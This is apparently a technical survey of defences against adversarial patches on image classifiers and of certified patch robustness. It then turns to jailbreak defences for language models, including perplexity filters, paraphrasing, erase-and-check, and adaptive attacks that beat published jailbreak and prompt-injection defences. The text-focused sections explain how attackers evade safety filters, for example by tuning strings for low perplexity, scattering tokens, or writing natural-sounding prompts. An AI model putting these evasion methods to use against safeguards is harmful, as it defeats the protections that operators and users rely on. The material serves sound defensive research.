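The traffic-sign classifier trained with the patch in a fixed place had an error rate of only 3.0% when the patch stayed there. Testing it only in that place would have made the defence look successful, although the classifier did worse when the patch moved. Howe and colleagues' text classifiers, trained on attack strings at the end of the text, had a similar gap between strings at the end and strings elsewhere.

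Training on patches didn't reduce accuracy on clean pictures, which is unusual for adversarial training. But searching for where to place the patches explains only part of the improvement, and it takes computing time that could go into optimising the pixels. When Rao and colleagues allowed each training attack 50 runs of the network, random placement gave an error rate of 35.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.5% for the full search. On traffic signs, a faster search that tries one direction at a time still beat random placement. The patches never covered the centre of the picture, so the results provide little evidence about patches there.

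*Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), a workshop paper, trained classifiers on faint attacks that survive transformations, and gained only 1.1% to 3.7% in robustness. Later work on patch defences has trained on a wider variety of attacks. Zheng and colleagues got much larger gains by retraining patch finders on dozens of kinds of patch. One finder's precision on a kind of patch missing from the training set rose from 4% to 71%, but another's rose only from 18% to 22%. They didn't design these test patches against the retrained finders, so the gains don't show what an adaptive attacker could do.

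### Filtering and rewriting prompts

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain and colleagues tried the text versions of these ideas on GCG strings. The simplest is a perplexity filter. It blocks a prompt $X$ if the average surprise of its tokens,

$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_i\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

exceeds a threshold. Gibberish has a high score because a language model can't predict it. With the threshold set at the highest score of any plain AdvBench request, the filter stopped at least 99% of the attacked prompts on every model.

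They then made the attack adaptive by adding perplexity to GCG's loss. With a weight of 0.1 on perplexity, the strings nearly always passed a filter that scored the whole prompt, but only about 20% passed one that scored ten tokens at a time. A higher weight ruined the attack. Shortening the string from 20 tokens to 10 raised the pass rate on the stricter filter to about a third. An image attack would normally fool the model and evade the filter easily. The stricter filter also blocked about 9% of ordinary requests, too many for a chat service to refuse outright.

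Paraphrasing sends the prompt through a second language model, which rewords it before the chat model receives it. The original strings did badly:

| Model | Success with the string | After paraphrasing | Plain request, no string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca complied with most harmful requests even without the attack, so a defence had little to restore. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by roughly 10% to 15%.

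An adaptive attacker needs a prompt that the second model will reword into the working string. Jain and colleagues showed that GCG can find one when the attacker has that model's weights. In their example, Llama 2 returned all ten tokens of the target string, but they give no success rate for the attack.

Their third defence, retokenisation, randomly splits tokens into smaller ones, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing", without changing the text. At the best setting, attack success fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but didn't fall on a third model, Falcon. They also tried attacking with strings of single characters separated by spaces, which leave little to split. These did no better on Vicuna or Guanaco than the original strings. However, they optimised the new strings with normal tokenisation. They didn't test strings optimised by averaging over random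 splits, which is the attack vision researchers would try first.

### EOT against random rewording

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) applied EOT to text in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*. The attacks swap words for close substitutes until a classifier changes its label, for instance from positive to negative for a film review. The defence replaced words with random synonyms in any text that a detector flagged as odd. The adaptive attacker made several randomised copies of each candidate text and judged the candidate by its average score across those copies.

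Averaging helped the attacks only a little, lowering the defended classifier's accuracy by between 1.9 and 7.4 percentage points across four datasets and two attacks. On short film reviews, accuracy under one attack fell from 72.3% to 65.8%.

Wang and colleagues offer three reasons. First, the words in a sentence have a limited number of substitutes, so perhaps few adversarial texts keep working under the randomness. Second, the attacks search through combinations of words instead of following a gradient. Third, averaging in images makes a noisy gradient more accurate and so guides the search, but in text it can only reject candidates that don't work reliably.

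This is evidence that EOT can be weaker in text, but jailbreaks are different because a jailbreaker doesn't have to preserve the wording or look natural. That leaves far more strings to search, and GCG does use gradients to shortlist them. The adaptive attack also averaged over the synonyms but included no term for evading the detector.

The same work also tested back translation, which paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back. It was the best of four random defences against finished attacks, with an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 34.9% without a defence. When the attacks ran against the defended classifier from the start, average accuracy was 43.8%. Against one of them it was 8.5%, lower than the 11.8% with no defence. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the translation model, which is a neural network that an attacker can fool too. Random synonyms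 did better against attacks run this way than against finished ones, because the changing scores misled the attacker's search.

### Scattered tokens against filters

A text attacker can also get around a filter by changing where the adversarial tokens go. Jeong and colleagues tested GCG with the tokens at the end and with the tokens scattered according to their slot scores.

| Defence | GCG at the end | Scattered tokens |
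|---|---|---|
| delete tokens from the end and check what remains | 0% | 52% |
| delete tokens from anywhere and check what remains | 24% | 70% |
| perplexity filter | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 16% | 16% |

The first defence is designed for adversarial strings at the end of a prompt, so it doesn't cover tokens inside the request. Scattering tokens through the request raised the success of three improved versions of GCG against this defence from 0% to between 56% and 66%. Scattering also helped against SmoothLLM, which randomly changes the prompt.

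Scattering the gibberish did not help against the perplexity filter, which stopped every attack with all four methods, because the text was still gibberish. But Jeong and colleagues' attack has no term for perplexity, so its zero success rate is as little evidence about an adaptive attacker as the 78% accuracy in Chiang and colleagues' first test. Jeong and colleagues' search also stopped as soon as GPT-4 judged a reply harmful. A defence could block weak successes and so make the search run longer, which helps explain why some defended models had higher final success rates than undefended ones.

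### Attackers who write ordinary sentences

In 2023, Jain and colleagues left open whether simple text defences were strong or the available optimisers were weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives fairly clear evidence that the optimisers were weak. Its attacks broke or badly weakened 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of these defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

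They did this largely without better gradient methods, which they still consider unreliable for text. In one method, a language model proposes attacks and learns from their scores. Another keeps the best attempts and has a language model vary them. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

The defences covered the main ideas in use:

- Two defences that mark or repeat the trusted instructions had held standard attacks to success rates as low as 1%. The search method succeeded more than 95% of the time.
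- A model trained to resist injections went from 2% on a fixed test set to 96%. One trained against jailbreaks failed in every case.
- Of four classifiers meant to detect injections, three let through over 90% of attacks and the fourth 71%.
- One defence runs the model a second time with a different, hidden task and compares its actions. The search beat it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time with that knowledge.

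In the last pair of figures, most of the success came from searching hard against the live system, and knowing the design added 19 points. On a subset of the tests, the human participants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

Many of the successful attack texts read like normal business messages or requests, which leaves little for a perplexity filter to detect. Nasr and colleagues also draw a parallel with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks has repeatedly failed. Training has given meaningful robustness only when the attacks are re-optimised inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack used there.

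### What a fair test includes

The vision results imply that anyone testing a text defence should optimise the attack over both the defence's own transformations and the attack's placement. For a defence that randomly alters prompts, the attacker can reuse the averaged loss for movable strings, averaging over the defence's random transformations and searching for the best slot instead of averaging over slots. If there is a filter, the loss should also include its score. If the attacker can scatter tokens, the search should cover layouts instead of single slots. Both the traffic-sign classifier and the filter for strings at the end show that leaving out placement can be as misleading as leaving out the transformations.

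The rule is harder to follow in text than in images. A cleaned image usually stays close to the original, so the attacker can still get a useful gradient, but a paraphraser can drop a gibberish string completely. That leaves the optimisation with nothing to follow, as also happens when an application cuts the string off. The attacker first has to get a string past the paraphraser, which is much harder without access to its weights.

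The protection from paraphrasing applies to attacks that depend on exact tokens. A paraphraser has to preserve meaning to avoid spoiling ordinary requests, so an attack that works through its meaning has a good chance of surviving. Nasr and colleagues' most successful attacks worked this way.

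## How can an image classifier be certified against a patch at any location?

A proof that a patch can't change a classifier's prediction has to hold for every possible patch at every position, which is far too many combinations to test one by one. A 32-by-32 patch covers only about 2% of a 224-by-224 image, the usual input size for ImageNet classifiers, but it fits at 37,249 positions, and the number of possible patches at each position is enormous.

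Most certificates rely on the fact that a patch is all in one piece, so wherever it lies, it can overlap only a limited number of small regions of the image. The defender can calculate this limit in advance. If the classifier's answer would stay the same even with an attacker controlling that many regions, it doesn't matter which ones the patch touches.

### Bounding the output at every location

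The first certificate didn't use this shortcut. After breaking two defences that clean patches out of pictures, Chiang and colleagues took each location in turn and calculated how far a patch there could move the network's output. Every pixel under the patch may have any value from 0 to 1, while the others keep their exact values. The method, interval bound propagation, carries these ranges through the network layer by layer. If a layer computes $Wz+b$ from its inputs $z$, and the inputs have ranges with midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $\rho$, the outputs have

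$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad \rho'=|W|\,\rho,$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix of weights with their signs removed. At the last layer, this gives a lowest possible score for the right label and a highest possible score for each of the others. If the right label still wins on these figures at every location, the picture has a certificate.

The ranges are valid but wider than necessary, because the calculation treats values as independent when they aren't. If two values in a layer are both copies of a pixel between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the calculation allows anything from −1 to 1. The excess grows from layer to layer, so the network has to be trained to keep its ranges narrow, which lowers its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 5-by-5 patches, three certified networks averaged 33.9% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 66.5% for undefended ones. Under attack, their accuracy fell only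 a little further, to 29.1%, and 24.9% of pictures had a certificate.

The other problem was computing time, because a 5-by-5 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 picture at 784 positions and each needs its own pass through the network. Training a larger network on all of them would have taken almost 15 days. Chiang and colleagues trained it on a few positions at a time and checked every position only at the end, which raised certified accuracy to 30.3% and clean accuracy to 47.8%. They wrote that the method was "unlikely to scale to ImageNet", where patches have far more possible positions and the networks are much larger.

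### Votes from small regions

Levine and Feizi (2020) use the counting argument in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. Their classifier receives only ablations of the image, which are copies where everything outside a small region is blank. It votes on each ablation, and the label with the most votes wins. A patch can change a vote only if it overlaps the visible region in that ablation.

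They had earlier defended against attackers who can change any few pixels by using ablations that kept a random scatter of pixels. This works poorly against patches. Suppose an 8-by-8 picture has a 3-by-3 patch somewhere in it. If the classifier uses four pixels picked at random, the chance that at least one belongs to the patch is 0.463. If it uses a 2-by-2 block instead, the chance falls to 0.25, because neighbouring pixels tend to hit or miss the patch together, while each scattered pixel has a nearly independent chance of hitting it.

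The count for any size follows from the same picture. Suppose the patch is $m$ pixels wide and the region is $s$ pixels wide. Going from left to right, the first region to touch the patch overlaps it by a single pixel on the left, and the last overlaps it by a single pixel on the right. Between them there are $m+s-1$ starting positions. If the regions are columns as tall as the picture, that is the whole count. For square blocks, the same holds vertically, so the numbers of touched regions are

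$$\Delta_{\text{column}}=m+s-1,\qquad \Delta_{\text{block}}=(m+s-1)^2 .$$

In the example, with $m=3$ and $s=2$, the patch touches 16 of the 64 blocks, which is the 0.25 above. Blocks that run past the edge of the image wrap around to the opposite side, so a patch in a corner touches as many blocks as one in the middle.

At worst, the attacker controls every touched vote. Each one can take a vote from the winner and give it to a rival, which cuts the lead by two. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for label $c$, no patch of the stated size can overturn that label when

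$$n_c\ \ge\ \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c>c']\big)+2\Delta .$$

The term $\mathbf 1[c>c']$ handles ties. A tie goes to the lower-numbered label, so a label needs one extra vote against any rival with a lower number.

If a picture is 32 pixels wide and each column is 4 pixels wide, a 5-by-5 patch touches $5+4-1=8$ of the 32 columns, so the required lead is 16. If 24 columns vote "ship" and 8 vote "plane", an attacker who turns 8 ship votes into plane votes makes the result 16 to 16. "Ship" wins this tie if it has the lower class number. Otherwise it would have needed a lead of 17.

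The classifier can try all 32 columns, so the result is exact. Scattered pixels can be chosen in too many ways to try them all. For example, there are about $4\times10^{73}$ ways to keep 45 of the 784 pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit. The defender therefore has to sample, and can only say that the certificate is very probably right. The "(De)" in the title refers to removing this randomness by trying every column.

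Columns worked better than blocks, even though the patch in the example touches a quarter of the columns and only 6% of the 4-by-4 blocks. A column contains 128 pixels, while a block contains only 16, which is very little to recognise a ship from. Scattered pixels are both harder to recognise an image from and more likely to include part of the patch. If the classifier used 128 of them for each vote, about 97% of its votes would include part of the patch.

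Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures against 5-by-5 patches, with 83.8% accuracy on clean pictures, and training took about a sixth as long as for the interval method. On handwritten digits, the interval method certified more, 60.4% to 52.4%. On ImageNet, they certified 13.9% of pictures against patches covering about 2% of the picture. Local Gradient Smoothing, one of the broken cleaning defences, had the same accuracy under attack, but no better attack can lower the certified figure. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was only 44.6%, because one narrow strip of a photograph often isn't enough to tell a thousand classes apart.

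### Networks that cope with mostly blank pictures

A convolutional network is badly suited to classifying a single column of an image. It spends most of its computation on blank areas, and because it combines neighbouring pixels, it needs many layers to connect the top of the column with the bottom. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) keeps Levine and Feizi's voting scheme but uses a vision transformer, in which every tile can exchange information with every other tile from the first layer on. The method also removes completely blank tiles before the transformer processes them. With columns 19 pixels wide, only 28 or 42 of the usual 196 tiles are left. Each remaining tile still carries its position, so accuracy hardly changes.

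These are their results on ImageNet for a 2% patch. The first two networks are of similar size, and so are the next two.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S (transformer) | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, every tenth column only | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

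The patch touches 50 of the 224 columns, so the winning label needs a lead of just over 100 votes. The transformers reach that lead more often because they classify more of the columns correctly. Widening the columns to 37 pixels raised ViT-B's clean accuracy to 73.2% and left certified accuracy at 38.2%. Wider columns make each vote more reliable but let the patch touch 68 columns instead of 50, and on ImageNet the two effects roughly cancelled out.

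Transformers help here even though Gu and colleagues found them easier to fool with a single well-placed patch. The two results are compatible because the proof already assumes that the attacker controls every vote the patch touches, so the guarantee depends only on how well the network classifies the untouched strips.

PatchGuard, from 2020, uses networks in which each feature depends on only a small window of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of features. If the windows are 17 pixels wide and start 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch overlaps at most six windows in each direction and can corrupt at most 36 of the 676 features in a 224-by-224 picture. When PatchGuard combines the features, it masks suspicious ones to limit the damage from such a group. It certified 26.0% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the picture, but clean accuracy was only about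 55%, because small windows hide the overall shape of an object. Each PatchGuard model is also built for one mask size, and Salman and colleagues note that it certifies nothing against larger patches.

### Covering the patch with a mask

The opposite approach leaves most of the picture visible and masks one region at a time. If the defender tries enough masks, one of them will cover the patch completely, but it is hard to know which one.

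For the weaker goal of detecting an attack, the defender doesn't need to know where the patch is. Suppose the classifier labels a clean picture correctly under each mask on its own, and an attacker then adds a patch. Under the mask that covers the patch, the picture is identical to the clean one under the same mask, so the classifier still labels it correctly. If the patch makes the unmasked answer wrong, the two answers differ and the defence raises an alarm. Minority Reports, also from 2020, is a detection defence of this kind. On a certified picture, an attacker can't cause a wrong answer without setting off the alarm, but can set it off at will, which is a serious weakness in a car without a driver to take over.

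In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) recover the right label without ever abstaining, and their method works with any classifier. It starts with a covering set of masks, meaning that every possible patch lies entirely under at least one of them. For patches up to $p$ pixels wide and masks that start $s$ pixels apart, the masks have to be at least

$$p+s-1$$

pixels wide. To check this, take the last mask that starts at or before the patch's left edge. The patch starts at most $s-1$ pixels further right, so it ends at most $p+s-1$ pixels from the start of the mask, which is still inside.

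For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, with six masks in each direction, the masks are 64 pixels wide and spaced 33 pixels apart. These 36 masks cover the patch at any of its 37,249 possible positions. Each mask hides four times the patch's area. Using more masks would allow each to be smaller, but the computation would take longer.

The defence then works as follows:

1. Classify the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that label.
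2. If they don't, find the most common answer, and take each mask that gave a different one. Keep that mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all of these answers agree, return that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common answer from the first round.

A majority vote would fail here because the patch may be completely hidden under just one mask, so the right label could have one vote and a wrong label 35. The second round tests that single dissenting prediction by adding further masks to the image that produced it. If the first mask hid the patch, the others only hide parts of a clean picture, and the prediction should stay the same.

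### Why agreement under every pair of masks is a proof

To certify a clean picture, the defender checks that the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs. If all 666 answers are right, no patch of the stated size can make the defence return a wrong label. Call a mask that hides the patch $M$. The algorithm can return a label in three ways, and none of them can go wrong:

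- **All first-round answers agree.** One of them is the answer under $M$, where the patch is gone. That answer is right, so they all are.
- **A dissenting mask passes the second round.** One of the second masks was $M$. With $M$ in place the picture is just the clean picture under two masks, so that answer is right. All the second-round answers agree with it, so the returned label is right too.
- **The most common answer wins by default.** If it were wrong, $M$ would have been a dissenter in the first round. Every second mask on top of $M$ gives the right label, so $M$ would have passed the second round and the algorithm would never have reached this step.

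The certificate is easy to check, since it needs only 666 ordinary runs of the classifier.

With a vision transformer, Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the picture at any location. Clean accuracy was 83.9%, less than a point below the same transformer without a defence. With a ResNet, certified accuracy was 53.0% and clean accuracy was 81.6%. On CIFAR-10, the transformer reached 89.1% certified accuracy against 2.4% patches, compared with 60.0% for the best earlier defence. The improvement over the voting methods is large because the classifier uses most of the picture instead of a strip.

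Certified accuracy falls as patches grow, to 46.1% for 64-by-64 patches and 20.5% for patches covering a quarter of the picture. The defence took about 0.7 seconds per picture with 36 masks. A much smaller mask set cut the time to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

Xiang and colleagues compared their defence with Minority Reports, using the same masks and transformer for both. At its most cautious setting, Minority Reports certified 74.3% of pictures, but with lower clean accuracy. When they set it to a clean accuracy of about 84%, it certified around 60%, roughly the same as PatchCleanser, which provides a stronger guarantee. Detection has since improved. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a detector that can certify almost every picture it classifies correctly.

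### Is one round of masking enough?

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest recent figure, 75.5% certified accuracy for a 2% patch on ImageNet, with 84.5% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. CertMask uses only one round of masking, with masks that overlap so that at least $k$ of them cover any possible patch ($k=6$ in the main tests). If all the masked images get the same label, the defence returns it. If they don't, and one label appears exactly $k$ times, the defence returns that label, on the reasoning that those $k$ predictions should come from the images where the patch is hidden. Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

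The 75.5% is hard to accept as a certificate in PatchCleanser's sense, because the paper's four theorems establish only when a mask hides a patch and how many masks it takes to hide every patch $k$ times. None proves that the voting rule returns the right label when an attacker designs the patch with the rule in mind.

Some sets of answers break the rule. Suppose there are 30 masks, and the six that hide the patch give "dog", the right label. The attacker influences the other 24 answers. If 23 of them are "cat" and one is "dog", then "dog" appears seven times, no label appears exactly six times, and "cat" wins as the most common. A real patch might not be able to produce these answers, but a certificate has to rule them out. PatchCleanser gives this problem as the reason for its second round, because the right answer is certainly among the masked predictions but an adaptive attacker can make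 it hard to pick out.

CertMask's figure may be closer in meaning to a detection certificate, which also needs only single masks. It is also doubtful that CertMask saves time. Lyu and colleagues stress that its number of classifier runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of the number of masks. But by their formula, covering every 2% patch six times with the 48-pixel masks they used takes 1,176 masks, whereas PatchCleanser needs at most 666 runs with its usual 36 masks.

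### When the picture may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certificates apply to clean test images with known labels, so the user of a deployed system can't rely on them to decide whether to trust its answer for a new image.

The same check can be run on each incoming picture by using the classifier's own answer in place of the true label. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that a picture certified when clean will always fail this check if a patch has changed the classifier's answer. The mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, which differs from the new one, so the picture gets no certificate.

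Their solution relies on the fact that if a picture differs from its clean original only inside one patch, changing that area again can restore the original. So if a defence can prove that no single patch would change its answer for the incoming picture, it must give the same answer for the clean original.

Proving this takes more masks, because a picture with one patch may get a second patch elsewhere. MRCert looks for one mask under which the answer stays the same no matter which three further masks it adds. To guarantee in advance that a clean picture and all its patched versions will be certified, the classifier has to give the same answer under every combination of four masks.

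The table gives results for clean ImageNet pictures. PatchCURE is a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and VOT is a recent voting defence based on ablations. The last column is the share of pictures that the defence classifies correctly and whose patched versions are all guaranteed to get a certificate.

| Patch | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Patched versions certified too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
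| 16 × 16 | VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 × 16 | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16 × 16 | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 × 32 | VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32 × 32 | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32 × 32 | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues also ran a real attack on 500 pictures. Among the patched ImageNet pictures that fooled the plain classifier, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of those with 16-pixel patches and 24.8% of those with 32-pixel patches. PatchCURE certified none, as follows from the proof, although it still recovered the right label for many.

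Even this certificate guarantees only that the patch didn't change the label. The label can still be wrong, because the defence can certify a mistake it would also have made on the clean image.

### What the certificates assume

All of these defences need an upper bound on the patch's size. The voting methods use it to set $\Delta$, and the masking methods use it to set the width of the masks. Overestimating the size is safe but lowers certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser still did better than all the earlier defences when they assumed four times the true area.

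Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, try to estimate the patch's size from the picture. They start with masks larger than any patch they expect, up to a quarter of the picture, and shrink them until no mask restores a consistent answer. In their tests, the estimates were too high. For a patch 50 pixels wide, the estimate was 85 pixels, which cut certified accuracy from 53.2% to 31.9%.

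The larger problem is that the method assumes a patch fools the classifier whenever even one of its pixels is showing. Yang and colleagues present this as the strongest possible attack, but the assumption also makes the patch's size easier to estimate. If a patch stops working when half covered, a mask smaller than the patch would restore the right answer, and the method could underestimate the patch's size. An attacker could design a patch to cause this error.

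Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. A mask that covers a square also covers any patch that fits inside that square, but it may not cover a long thin strip of the same area. To defend against every rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture, Xiang and colleagues used masks for six different shapes. Certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet pictures was 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for 1% squares alone. Defending against two patches requires masks in pairs, and certification then requires the right answer under every combination of four masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two 1% squares and 63.2% for one 2% square, although both attacks cover the same number of pixels.

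Most of this work also concerns classifiers that give each image a single label. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified patch defences to classifiers that can give an image several labels, and reports guaranteed precision and recall instead of certified accuracy.

The last assumption is that the picture stays recognisable with parts of it hidden. That holds for most photographs of dogs but not for speed-limit signs, which are distinguished by a couple of digits in the middle. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. It certifies a sign only if the classifier labels all 666 masked copies correctly. With normally trained classifiers, it certified 1.7% of signs on a small network and 4.8% on a ResNet-50, although both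 classified over 93% of clean signs correctly with the defence running. On the small network, a single mask near the border caused about 3% errors, but one over the centre caused 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test was certified.

They then trained the classifiers on signs covered by random pairs of the defence's masks, with extra weight on the central ones, and left the defence and its proof unchanged. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% on the small network and 60.0% on the ResNet-50. On the ResNet-50, clean accuracy with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The retrained classifiers had evidently learned to use the clues that remain around a mask.

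Training can't remove the problem entirely. If two signs with different meanings differ only inside an area that a patch can cover, an attacker can make one identical to the other, so no classifier can be right about both. PatchCleanser can fail even before this limit is reached, because its masks are larger than the patch. In the small network's 32-by-32 pictures, the attacker's patch covers a 5-by-5 square, but the classifier has to be right with any two 9-by-9 squares masked.

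## Which patch certificates carry over to text, and at what cost?

Deleting an inserted string restores the original prompt word for word because the string didn't overwrite anything, whereas masking a patch leaves part of the image missing. The defender doesn't know which tokens to delete, but can try all the possibilities.

### Erasing the added tokens

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, built a certified defence against jailbreaks on this idea. Erase-and-check puts a safety filter in front of the chat model. The filter is a classifier that labels any text as harmful or safe. Against strings of up to $d$ tokens at the end of a prompt, the defence works as follows:

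1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete the last two tokens, and so on up to $d$.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions as harmful.

If an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions the defence checks is the original request. If the filter flags that request as harmful, the defence rejects the attacked prompt, whatever tokens the attacker chose. The same proof works for insertion (one block anywhere in the prompt) if the defence tries deleting every block of up to $d$ tokens. It also works for infusion (scattered tokens) if the defence tries deleting every set of up to $d$ tokens.

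Certified accuracy therefore equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, and measuring it doesn't require running an attack. Llama 2, prompted to act as the filter, labelled 92% of the 520 requests in AdvBench as harmful. DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, did so for all 120 requests they had kept for testing. These figures hold for every $d$ and all three kinds of attack. The certificate doesn't cover requests that the filter misses even without an attack, such as the 8% that Llama 2 missed.

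The proof treats a prompt as a sequence of tokens, but the defender receives text, which leaves a small gap between the proof and practice. If the string splits one of the request's tokens, deleting the string still restores the right text. But if the tokenizer merges the end of the request and the start of the string into a single token, deleting whole tokens can't restore the request exactly. Deleting characters instead would solve this, but it would require more checks.

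A single harmful version is enough to reject a prompt, whereas image defences usually need a majority. Kumar and colleagues also analysed a majority rule with the same deletions, which at $d=20$ could never certify a prompt against an adversarial string of more than 10 tokens. They can use the stricter rule because they certify only that harmful prompts won't pass as safe, and a jailbreaker has no reason to make a safe prompt look harmful. That reasoning is weaker for prompt injection, where someone who plants text in another person's document might be happy for the system to reject the document.

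### The number of checks

The cost depends heavily on where the attacker may put the tokens. These are the numbers of shortened versions for a 120-token input and up to 20 adversarial tokens:

| Adversarial tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| at the end | 20 |
| in one block anywhere | 2,210 |
| scattered | about $3.7\times10^{22}$ |

A block of $j$ tokens can start at $121-j$ places, and adding these up for every length from 1 to 20 gives 2,210. For scattered tokens, the count is

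$$\sum_{j=1}^{20}\binom{120}{j}.$$

At a million checks per second, that would take more than a billion years.

Kumar and colleagues measured the same jump, even on short prompts. With DistilBERT as the filter, checking every block of up to 20 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking every scattered set of up to two tokens took 0.32 seconds, rising to 4.59 seconds for up to four tokens and 28.11 seconds for up to six.

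In 2023, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* reported no known attack that scattered its tokens through the prompt, and included this case to show that its method could handle future threats. *SlotGCG* has since introduced such an attack, which uses 20 tokens. An average AdvBench request has 16 tokens, so the attacked prompt would have 36, and the defence would need to check about 55 billion versions of it. The certificate is still valid in principle, but it would take too much computation to use in practice.

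Kumar and colleagues also tried checking only some of the versions. Against GCG strings of up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, checking a random 30% of the versions caught over 90% of attacks. Another variant repeatedly deletes the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful, and it caught over 94% after nine deletions. Neither variant has a certificate, and the attacker had optimised the strings against the filter alone. An attacker who included the deletions in the optimisation could well do better.

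### Safe prompts that contain a harmful one

Each extra check gives the filter another chance to raise a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged one safe text in a thousand, independently each time, it would reject about 2% of safe prompts with 21 checks and 89% with 2,211. The true rate would be lower because the shortened versions overlap, so their errors aren't independent. Still, Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster when it checked blocks, and the researchers stopped at blocks of 12 tokens.

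For adversarial strings of up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, erase-and-check passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But the safe prompts were easy, partly because they averaged only about 15 tokens, so the longer deletions often left no text to misjudge. A 14-token prompt has only 105 different blocks however large $d$ is, which is probably why DistilBERT's running time hardly rose between $d=10$ and $d=30$. The prompts' topics, such as solar energy and the life of Marie Curie, were also far from anything harmful.

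Deleting the five words from "report" to "to" turns "How do I report someone who wants to hack a bank?" into "How do I hack a bank?" A defence that guarantees it will reject the second question even after five words are inserted must therefore reject the first one too. Better training can't change this, because the defence has no way to distinguish words inserted by an attacker from the same words written by an honest user. Two traffic signs with different meanings pose the same problem if they differ only in an area that a patch can cover.

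### Votes from windows of text

Levine and Feizi's voting method for images also has a counterpart in text, with windows of $s$ consecutive tokens in place of columns of pixels. As in an image, a replaced block of $m$ tokens touches at most $m+s-1$ windows, so the winning label's lead has to be more than

$$2(m+s-1).$$

Insertion works differently. Take the six tokens A B C D E F and windows of three. The windows are ABC, BCD, CDE and DEF. If an attacker inserts X after C, they become ABC, BCX, CXD, XDE and DEF. Two clean windows have gone and three new ones contain X. In general, an insertion inside the text removes up to $s-1$ clean votes and adds up to $m+s-1$ votes that the attacker may control. The lead therefore has to be more than

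$$(s-1)+(m+s-1)=m+2s-2.$$

This count requires a classifier that ignores absolute position, because DEF has moved one place to the right and that shift must not change its vote. In the image version, the classifier can use each strip's position, since a patch doesn't move the rest of the picture.

These are the leads that the winning label has to exceed when $m=20$, leaving ties aside:

| Window length | 20 tokens replaced | 20 tokens inserted inside | 20 tokens added at the end |
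|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 38 | 20 |
| 50 | 138 | 118 | 20 |
| 100 | 238 | 218 | 20 |

Defending against a string added at the end requires a much smaller vote lead because the string leaves every original window intact and adds only one new window per token. An attacker who instead inserts twenty single tokens at least 50 places apart can remove 49 clean votes and add 50 others with each token, so the lead would have to exceed 1,980.

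Shorter windows need a smaller lead in the vote, but ten tokens are often too few to judge what a text is about. With 50-token windows, even a unanimous vote can't survive an insertion of 20 tokens unless the input has at least 168 tokens, and a typical AdvBench request is shorter than one window.

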